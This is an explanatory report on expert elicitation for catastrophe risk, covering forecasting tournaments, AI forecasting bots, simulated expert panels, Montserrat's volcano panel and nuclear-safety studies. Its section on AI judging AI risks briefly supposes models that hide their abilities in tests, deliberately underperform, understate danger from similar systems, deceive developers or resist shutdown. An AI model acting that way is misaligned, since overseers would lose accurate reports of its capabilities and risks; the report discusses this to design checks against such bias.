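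According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. These are the medians for events by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
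| Extinction from any cause | 6 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some of them later blamed the format in comments on the announcement. Most team members used anonymous usernames, their notes were often hasty, and replies could take more than a week. But the institute's later adversarial collaboration, which included video calls, barely narrowed the gap either, so the format was probably not the main reason.

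Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have taken the risks more seriously than those who left.

The way the institute asked the question may matter too. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably be less affected. But even a thousandfold effect would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

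### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

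Both groups underestimated AI, however, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
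| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Average | 24.6 per cent | 9.7 per cent |

All four results occurred largely because language models improved faster than expected. If we count them as a single observation, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1, so someone who began by trusting both groups equally should give the experts about three quarters of the weight on AI progress. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the four results were independent.

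The experts on climate technology also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, and that expectation happened to be right for AI.

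### What the results imply about whom to trust

The superforecasters could read the experts' arguments, much as the proposal suggests, and were about as accurate as the experts on short-term questions. This modestly supports letting generalists make the estimate, but it doesn't show that they could have done as well without the experts.

Combining forecasts mattered more for accuracy than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. This supports asking several generalists instead of one.

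But even the median did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed current trends would continue, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. For AI test scores, a panel should start from the trend and ask for reasons to depart from it. Catastrophes have no trend to extend, and a rule that always predicts "no change" will have a perfect record until the first one happens.

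In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risk, so the best short-term forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. This gives little support to the common argument that the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk deserves more trust because of their track record. It also doesn't show that the experts' 3 per cent is right, or that both estimates are equally good. Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of individual skill, and skill at two-year forecasts may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

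The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, but predicting those forecasts takes social skill as well as forecasting skill.

A second set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. Longer-term questions like this should be a better test than the first 38, although they still won't establish how likely extinction is.

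### A monthly panel on AI

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. Because the panel asks the same people repeatedly, researchers can find out who is usually right about AI, which they couldn't do with a single survey.

One early result suggests that experts can underestimate the pace of AI progress. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The test set had only 15 problems,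 so GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent by solving five, and one or two lucky solutions would have made a large difference.

In the fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters.

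Experts and superforecasters on the panel gave similar forecasts on most questions, so choosing a different group wouldn't have helped much. When they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would take six months typically took six to 18. They have a commercial interest in optimism, but on this record their forecasts were among the closest.

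Someone who forecasts AI capabilities well may still misjudge other parts of the threat. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario of AI development, mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The chance of a catastrophe depends on political as well as technical developments, since governments may or may not tighten safeguards. An organiser could therefore use AI specialists' forecasts of capabilities and ask generalists to forecast how institutions will respond.

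### Simulated expert panels

AI models can also simulate the specialists. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a language model five expert roles, including a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. These simulated experts went through a Delphi process run by a simulated mediator. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, but an organiser can rerun the simulated version whenever the evidence changes.

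Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing every role on the panel, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The typical error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

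These correlations are impressive, but the task is much easier than estimating a risk. The panel filled one gap in a table of similar numbers, and most of its success came from knowing which AI systems are strong. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. A model's knowledge of other AI models won't help it estimate how many criminal groups will attempt an attack. The test also used a single round of answers, so it can't show whether the simulated discussion improves them.

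The panels were also overconfident. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. An analyst who used such ranges in a risk simulation would underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes.

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. Two panels of security experts had estimated the chance that someone with an AI assistant would succeed in developing malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5 points. On SaferAI's ransomware model, the simulated panels were close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on the numbers of attackers and attempts, where the humans had also disagreed most. The simulated panels matched the human estimates less well on how much melting ice sheets would add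 to sea-level rise. For 2050 with high warming, their median was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120.

An AI model's agreement with humans is weak evidence of its accuracy, since the humans may be wrong too. For example, a simulated panel of biologists that agreed with the experts who missed AI's progress on the virology test would also have been wrong.

Simulated panels may be most useful for finding faults in a questionnaire. On one ransomware question, both simulated panels estimated much lower ransoms than the human experts did. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the briefing's 30 per cent chance that a victim pays by its average payment of $550,000 to get $165,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median.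 An organiser could use simulated panels to catch such ambiguities before taking up any specialist's time.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of how well AI systems forecast real events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

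The superforecasters' forecasts in this comparison were two years old. The institute last collected them in July 2024 and had to adjust for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The company sells superforecasters' services, but both points are fair. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

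Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has fresher human forecasts. It pits a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. The average scores, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, show how quickly the gap has closed:

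| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave what happened a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means their probability was only 0.3 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

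AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. Typical questions in the spring season, according to Metaculus, were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Such events have frequent precedents or plenty of recent news, unlike an AI-enabled epidemic.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come with a market price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse on these questions than the price they were shown, and none clearly did better. The institute's own simple test models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The leading systems do far more research than these models, and the superforecasters saw prices too. But there is no trustworthy market price for an AI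 catastrophe, so an AI forecaster would lack a starting point that helped a great deal on ForecastBench.

Risk models also depend heavily on conditional probabilities, which AI systems seem to estimate less well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them in about 2025. Researchers there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on these questions. Until a newer test shows otherwise, an organiser should be wary of asking an AI model how likely an attack is to succeed given that it has passed the first four steps.

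### Copies that make the same mistakes

Having one model play five expert roles does not provide five independent judgments. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the simulated discussion, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In a separate test on the malware questions, they replaced the five security specialist roles with five identical superforecaster roles, and the panel's estimates changed by only 2 to 3 points.

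If five simulated experts share 90 per cent of their information, the earlier formula for overlapping information counts them as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent forecasters. Their close agreement after a discussion is then no reason for confidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and the disagreement between different models.

Using many models helps only up to a point and can't make up for poor forecasts. In Metaculus's summer season, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the −0.26 of the top ten, partly because most of the other bots were weaker forecasters.

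Different models can also share a bias. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible for most questions, but it could lead every bot to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI then solved one of these famous open problems in mathematics. Averaging the human and AI forecasts would not have helped, because both were too low.

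### AI systems judging risks from AI

AI models may also give biased estimates when the question is whether AI systems themselves will cause harm. A developer might, on purpose or by accident, train its models to sound reassuring about its products. A model that had learned to hide its abilities in tests might also understate the danger from systems like itself. Running more copies of the model would repeat the error, and there may be no outcome to check the estimates against.

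The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. The malware questions asked how much an AI assistant would help an attacker, so the simulated panels were in a sense assessing systems like themselves. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human panel, and GPT-5.1 was close to the more worried human panel. But these questions concern misuse by people, and a model that doesn't understate that risk could still be unreliable on whether AI systems would deceive their developers or resist being shut down.

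Hiding which system a question is about would remove one source of bias, but on the cybersecurity benchmarks the panels needed the names to give useful answers. An organiser could instead show a model the same test results twice, attributing them once to its own developer's system and once to a rival's. If the model gives a lower risk estimate for its own developer's system, the organiser should not rely on that model for such questions. If the two estimates are the same, the model could still be too optimistic about AI systems in general. People should therefore make the final estimate of whether AI systems would escape human control, and organisers should publish the models' answers separately.

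## How has expert elicitation performed at volcanoes?

The longest trial of expert elicitation at a volcano took place on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a panel's forecasts beat a simple baseline about three times out of four. This is encouraging, but panel members did the scoring, and the record covers only one volcano, which scientists monitored constantly for years. For AI risk, Montserrat is more useful as an example of how to run a panel than as evidence that experts can forecast catastrophes.

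### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

In 1902, a volcano on the French island of Martinique killed about 29,000 people within minutes. The main cause was a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash that kills almost everyone in its path. When a volcano on nearby Guadeloupe showed signs of unrest in 1976, the authorities put avoiding casualties above almost everything else. They evacuated a large part of the population for several months, but no major eruption followed.

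During the crisis, scientists argued in public with one another, with politicians and with the press. The risk analyst Willy Aspinall recalls in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2006) that the recriminations afterwards damaged the credibility of volcanology.

The crisis ended quietly, but the evacuation may still have been right. A 20 per cent chance of a deadly eruption could justify moving people out, even though doing so would turn out to be unnecessary four times out of five. But officials can't weigh a decision this way if all they hear from the experts is a quarrel. In 1994, a year before the next crisis began, Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that volcanologists use the classical model, which weights experts by their scores on seed questions, in future crises.

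### A hurried test on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory of 80 square kilometres, began to erupt in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. Around 12,000 people lived on the island. Scientists monitored earthquakes, ground movement and gas, but they had different specialisms and disagreed widely about what would happen next. The team giving advice also kept changing as scientists came and went.

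The team adopted the classical model and wrote its seed questions within weeks, including what percentage of deaths pyroclastic flows had caused worldwide and what a well-known evacuation had cost. Over the next decade, most of the more than 70 scientists and technicians who worked at the island's observatory answered the same questions.

The seed questions test whether people can judge their own uncertainty about volcanic hazards, but not whether they can interpret this volcano's earthquakes. The standard formula would still have given the highest scorer 48,000 times the weight of the lowest. Aspinall cut this ratio to 27 by treating the test as if it had only a third as many questions. The group's combined forecast remained about as well calibrated, but its ranges became wider. This adjustment seems a sensible compromise for any panel that has to write its seed questions in a hurry.

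Aspinall also values the method because it included local technicians and junior scientists. Some of them had more direct experience of the eruption than the visiting experts, but a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored them. Everyone answered semi-confidentially, which made it easier to give an honest opinion on matters of life and death.

The team used the answers to build an event tree for the next six months. Its branches covered whether molten rock would reach the surface, whether it would first emerge in an explosion or as a slowly growing dome of lava, and where pyroclastic flows would go. The team revised the probabilities as the eruption continued.

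### The deaths of June 1997

On 25 June 1997, part of the lava dome collapsed and pyroclastic flows killed 19 people. In *Eyewitness accounts of the 25 June 1997 pyroclastic flows and surges*, Loughlin, Baxter and colleagues reconstruct three pulses, the last of which did most of the damage to buildings and roads.

The victims were inside the exclusion zone, so the scientists and officials had recognised the danger there. *An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999), an independent review of the British government's response, gives the fullest account of why people were in the zone anyway. According to the review, the eruption had grown slowly, with long periods of apparently minor activity, and some islanders had begun to ignore official instructions.

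The authorities had also kept the island's airport open, although it lay in the path of possible flows. Scientists had warned them that this was a serious risk and that, in the worst case, people there might have only 90 seconds to escape. On 25 June, a flow came within 100 metres of the airport. Everyone got out, but clearing the site took up to five minutes. Clay and colleagues note that a late, minor change at the summit had sent the flow along a longer route. A coroner's inquest later found that keeping the airport open had contributed to the deaths elsewhere, according to *Premier Meade Summarises Key Lessons Montserrat Learned from Lives Lost*, a local news report.

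The scientists' warning about the airport and their advice about the exclusion zone were both sound, but the warning would look exaggerated and the advice would look like a failure if we judged them only by the number of deaths. The deaths show that good advice is not enough if people don't follow it, and the airport escaped partly by luck.

Two scientists had warned earlier, in a 1987 report, that the volcano threatened Plymouth, the capital, which the eruption later destroyed. Clay and colleagues found that this warning also made no impact on the authorities responsible for disaster planning, and a later disaster plan effectively ignored the volcano.

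### How the panel estimated casualties

After the deaths, the observatory consulted a wider group of scientists. On 14 August 1997, they set out the risks of continuing to live in and around the town of Salem, and the governor ordered an evacuation the next day. From December 1997, a panel working for the British government made assessments, usually every six months.

At the December meeting, small groups of specialists examined separate questions and presented their findings for everyone to criticise. A seismologist, for example, considered whether a large Caribbean earthquake could affect the volcano. The experts then gave their probabilities individually. If the answers differed widely, the organisers could reopen the discussion, which sometimes revealed that people had misunderstood the question.

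In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) describe how this continued until 2014. Both had served on the panel, and their account summarises a longer review of its work from 1997 to 2011. The panel typically considered 10 to 30 scenarios for the following year. Its members combined the observatory's data with computer models and experience of similar volcanoes, and the analysts used the classical model to weight the members' answers. The panel had to update its forecast whenever a significant event occurred at the volcano.

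Analysts then used the probabilities in a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how many people might die. In each run, the simulation calculated which areas a flow would reach and used census figures to count the people there. The results gave the chance of at least one death, at least ten deaths and so on.

An invented example shows how this helped officials make decisions. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a small flow that would kill 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of a large one that would kill 200, and the two cannot happen in the same year. The chance of at least 10 deaths is 6 per cent. If moving the nearest residents would prevent all deaths from the small flow and reduce deaths from the large one to 50, the chance of at least 10 deaths falls to 1 per cent. Officials can weigh that reduction against the cost of moving people.

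The analysts made such comparisons for real evacuation boundaries. *Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall, 2005) shows four options from December 1999, ranging from leaving people in the areas nearest the volcano to clearing everyone south of Salem. Other graphs compared the volcano's risks with those of hurricanes and earthquakes. The panel also estimated each resident's annual chance of dying, such as 1 in 1,000, and set it against everyday risks, a comparison that officials particularly liked.

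It is much less clear how much these figures affected decisions. The observatory gave the day-to-day advice, and the authorities never formally told the panel why they had moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge say that most decisions were consistent with the panel's estimates but that few, if any, can be traced directly to its advice. Montserrat also had no agreed level of tolerable risk, so even an accurate estimate could not determine whether an area should be open.

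### Were the forecasts accurate?

Much of the praise for the method concerns its usefulness. Resources for the Future (RFF 2010), a research organisation, reports that the volcanologists could produce guidance within two hours, including the chance of a violent explosion. According to Aspinall, all the volcanologists involved viewed the method favourably. Both points are relevant to anyone organising an AI panel, but neither shows whether the probabilities were right.

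For that, the panel's members compared 110 of its forecasts with what happened. They used the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a positive score means that the panel did better than an uninformed baseline, such as how often the event usually happens. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, gives the counts for all forecasts and for the "life critical" ones, from which we can work out the rest:

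| Forecasts | Better than the baseline | No better, or worse | Share better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-critical | 61 | 14 | 81 per cent |
| Other | 23 | 12 | 66 per cent |
| All | 84 | 26 | 76 per cent |

(Aspinall and Wadge give 83 per cent for the life-critical forecasts, but 61 out of 75 is 81 per cent.)

These results suggest that the panel knew something useful. But counting how often a forecaster beats a baseline can be misleading when most of the events are unlikely. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, and the baseline forecast is always 20 per cent. A forecaster who always says 10 per cent will beat the baseline in the 80 per cent of years when nothing happens. Yet the forecaster's average Brier score will be worse, at 0.17 against 0.16, because of the large penalty when the event does happen. A forecaster who understates every danger by half could therefore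 win about as often as the Montserrat panel did. The average skill score would be a better test than the number of wins.

The 14 failures on life-critical questions included some important life-threatening scenarios. Aspinall seems to attribute this to experts overstating some dangers out of caution. Overstating a danger is more forgivable than understating it, but it still matters on a small island where people lose their homes each time the exclusion zone is extended.

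The 110 forecasts also amount to fewer than 110 independent tests, because the panel forecast the year ahead every six months, so one event could settle two rounds of forecasts. The most important changes were rare too. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, by Wadge, Voight and colleagues, lists five phases of lava growth between 1995 and 2010, so the panel had only four chances to see growth resume after a pause.

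Aspinall and Wadge also report that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the size and intensity they had considered. The volcano killed no one after June 1997, they report, although several later flows could easily have done so if officials had not restricted access. The panel can take only part of the credit, because most islanders had left by then, leaving a population of just over 4,000.

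The scorecard does not show whether weighting the experts helped, because it does not compare the weighted forecasts with equally weighted ones. The panel could also have improved its seed questions after a few years by using its members' record of predicting this volcano. That record was a more relevant test than questions colleagues had written in the first weeks of the crisis.

### Combining signals at Montserrat and Santorini

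Aspinall's 2013 lecture also shows how a Bayesian network can combine evidence from different specialists. In an example for Montserrat, the chance that the eruption would restart was 23 per cent before anyone entered the latest observations. High gas output and swelling deep underground raised it to 42 per cent, and low-frequency earthquakes raised it further to 63 per cent. The specialists in gas, ground movement and earthquakes did not each have to estimate the chance of an eruption. The network also included the reliability of each type of measurement.

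Aspinall built a similar network during unrest at the Greek volcano Santorini. On 20 March 2012, it gave these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 per cent |
| Molten rock rises but fails to reach the surface | 32.4 per cent |
| Lava flow or dome first | 29.8 per cent |
| Explosion first | 0.4 per cent |

The unrest ended without an eruption, an outcome to which the network had assigned a 70 per cent probability. This result favours the network over a forecaster who had assigned it 40 per cent, but only by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. It would take many such episodes to show that the network was well calibrated.

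Expert estimates for Vesuvius, near Naples, have not been checked against an outcome, because the volcano has not erupted since 1944. Estimates for AI catastrophes have the same problem. At Vesuvius, experts estimated how likely pyroclastic flows would be to enter each surrounding area in a fairly large eruption. For four areas, their central estimates were between 92 and 95 per cent. For a fifth, the estimate was 45 per cent, with a range from 10 to 84. Planners can use these estimates to see where evacuation is clearly necessary and where more research might change the plan.

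### Volcanologists who contradict themselves

Knowing a volcano well does not guarantee coherent probabilities. *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) reports a 2011 survey of scientists at volcano observatories about the volcanoes they worked on. The scientists were asked how likely a major eruption was within 3, 30 and 300 years, and how long it would be before an eruption had at least an even chance and before it was certain.

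Of 70 respondents, 50 gave answers that contradicted each other. Ten scientists thought an eruption was more likely within 3 years than within 30, which is impossible because the longer period includes the shorter one. Eighteen said it would take longer for an eruption to reach an even chance than to become certain. People with more education did no better, and those who felt confident in their answers were hardly more consistent.

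Verbal answers were usually more consistent, but people meant different things by them. At the unlikely end of the scale, scientists who chose the same rating for the next three years could give probabilities several orders of magnitude apart. About a fifth of the scientists refused to give a numerical probability, and some said the uncertainty was too great.

The survey probably exaggerates the problem for a well-run panel, because respondents had no facilitator and nothing depended on their answers. The wording may also have caused some of the contradictions. Donovan and colleagues suggest that some people who expected an eruption within 3 years may have left it out when they considered the next 30. Either way, an organiser can catch contradictions by asking important questions in two ways and returning conflicting answers to the expert. This check would be easy to add to an AI panel, where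 many probabilities are small and experts may have even less practice in stating them.

### What carries over to AI risk

The Montserrat panel kept the same basic method for 17 years, so changes in its estimates were more likely to reflect changes in the volcano than in the procedure. The panel also updated its estimates whenever something important happened. An AI panel could likewise keep the same basic method, meet on a regular schedule, and hold extra meetings after the release of a much more capable model or the results of a major laboratory trial. Outsiders could score its near-term forecasts of test results or numbers of attacks.

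An AI panel would get worse feedback than the Montserrat panel did. The Montserrat panel forecast some of the dangerous events themselves and scored those forecasts, while an AI panel could score only its forecasts of milder events.

The experts on Montserrat also studied different signs of the same process, the movement of molten rock beneath one mountain. If gas output and earthquakes both increased, they had a shared physical theory to explain why. A biologist, a machine-learning researcher and a specialist in criminal groups do not study a single process like this, so they will find it harder to say how one person's evidence bears on another's.

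Volcanologists' instruments are also more dependable. A seismometer measures this year's earthquakes on the same scale as last year's, whereas tests of AI systems quickly become too easy, and a system might deliberately underperform on them. A volcano does not react to evacuations or forecasts, but attackers may look for a way around a new safeguard, so an estimate of its benefits can go out of date as soon as a company adopts it.

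The contrast with AI is greatest for extreme events. In December 1997, the panel considered an eruption about 100 times more intense than the largest explosion so far. Nothing like it had ever happened on Montserrat, but eruptions of that size occur about once every 25 years among the world's roughly 1,500 volcanoes, so an average volcano has about a 1 in 37,500 chance of one each year. The experts could then adjust this figure upwards because the volcano was already active. They could also adjust it downwards because its thick, crystal-rich molten rock was unlike the kind that usually produces such eruptions, though they declined to call one impossible. An AI catastrophe has no similar set of cases to compare it with, so experts would have to choose the starting figure as well as the adjustments.

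## How has expert elicitation performed in nuclear safety?

Nuclear engineers began estimating the chance of a disaster at a large power reactor before one had happened, so their field is a closer precedent for AI risk than volcanology. In fifty years they have learned much about organising experts and finding weak points in a plant. But too few accidents have happened to show whether their estimates of the overall chance of an accident are right, and experts have a mixed record on smaller questions with known answers.

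### The first attempts to see the whole reactor

No engineer, seismologist or doctor understands every part of a reactor accident. It can start with a broken pump, an operator's mistake or an earthquake. The harm then depends on how molten fuel behaves, how much pressure the containment building can bear, which way the wind blows and what radiation does to the body.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large attempt to combine the separate parts of reactor risk into an overall estimate. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed it for US nuclear regulators. His team used event trees and fault trees to study two plants, and estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. Cooke (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, credits the team with publishing all the experts' raw answers, which showed how widely they differed. But the team chose the distributions for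 its calculations in a way that Cooke calls "rather inscrutable", so readers could not tell how it had settled the disagreement.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but that the team had certainly understated its uncertainty. This is a serious fault because a wider range can raise the mean even when the median stays the same. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000 and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean is about 1 in 12,000 if the 90 per cent range extends a factor of five either way, and about 1 in 2,400 if it extends a factor of 30.

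The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used experts more formally in its next major study, NUREG-1150 (1990), which covered five plants. The organisers divided the hardest questions among panels by subject, such as the behaviour of molten fuel, the strength of the containment building and the escape of radioactive material. They trained the experts to state probabilities, gave them time to study the questions and had them discuss their analyses. They then questioned each expert separately, recorded their reasons and averaged the experts' answers with equal weights. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

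Equal weighting meant that the experts' reasons had no effect on the final numbers. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) gives an example in which two experts disagree only because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. An equally weighted average falls halfway between them whatever the merits of the evidence. Someone who had studied both arguments might decide that the evidence matters for moderate values of the quantity being estimated but not for very low ones, and draw a probability curve that differs from the average.

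### Testing the experts on radioactive fallout

In the 1990s, the European Union and the NRC jointly studied what happens after radioactive material escapes from a plant. Seven panels assessed 1,359 quantities, including 165 seed questions. Data from Cooke and Goossens show how well the combined forecasts were calibrated on the seeds:

| Panel | Experts | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
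| Spread through the air | 8 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Settling on the ground without rain | 8 | 0.001 | 0.52 |
| Settling on the ground in rain | 7 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Movement through animals | 7 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Radiation dose inside the body | 8 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Early effects on health | 9 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Higher scores are better, and with equal weights, three of the seven panels scored below 0.05. Averaging usually protects against overconfidence by widening the ranges, but here it often didn't widen them enough. Performance weighting raised two of the three above that level, although the comparison favors it because the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score them.

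The panels had been chosen with equal weighting in mind. Cooke and Goossens describe the organisers' aim as political consensus, where each interest group supplies the same number of experts and every expert counts equally. An AI panel with equal numbers from companies, governments and campaign groups could likewise be acceptable to everyone. But the fallout study shows that a fair panel can still be badly calibrated, so the members would be worth testing even if the organisers had promised to weight them equally.

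### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

Two studies in the late 1980s estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC paid the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study 69 sites, and the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) studied most of the same ones. Livermore questioned experts individually about both where earthquakes start and how strongly they shake the ground. EPRI put its earthquake experts into teams and had its own analysts weight the models of ground motion.

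Budnitz and colleagues report that the two groups' medians were fairly similar, but their means differed significantly at most sites. The difference affected several areas of policy, and for years nobody could fully explain it. Both computer programs gave similar results when analysts ran them with the same input, so the groups' judgments and how they combined them mattered more than the software.

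Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to one expert's model of ground motion, particularly for plants built on rock. As in the earlier example of four experts at 0.1 per cent and one at 20 per cent, a single high answer can raise the mean without changing the median. Budnitz and colleagues say that in some past studies one indefensibly high estimate outweighed all the others, producing a result that even the outlying expert wouldn't regard as representative of the field.

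EPRI's inputs were also open to question. For some plants, its study assumed that the surrounding zone would have no earthquakes above magnitude 5. An analyst who dropped Livermore's outlier to make the two studies agree might therefore have moved the answer in the wrong direction.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993, the NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC. Its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, decided not to rule on which study was correct. They concluded that such disagreements came mainly from the way analysts had organised the experts, and they proposed separating four roles:

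- A resource expert supplies data or knows a particular method. This might be a geologist who has mapped the faults near a plant.
- A proponent argues for one theory.
- An evaluator weighs all the theories, including any of their own.
- An integrator turns the evaluations into one probability distribution for the informed technical community.

One person can play several of these roles at different times, but everyone must know which role that person is playing.

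The process has four levels, and Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the first three with a bridge in Illinois. At Level 1, one analyst reads the literature and acts as both evaluator and integrator. At Level 2, the analyst also contacts the experts. For example, if a geologist believes that large earthquakes strike the area every 250 to 500 years, the analyst might ask how certain the dates are. At Level 3, the analyst brings the rival experts together to debate. Level 4 has a panel of evaluators, and the integrator also runs their discussions. A full study for a nuclear plant could cost more than a million dollars, so it helps that analysts can study one disputed issue at Level 3 and the rest at Level 1.

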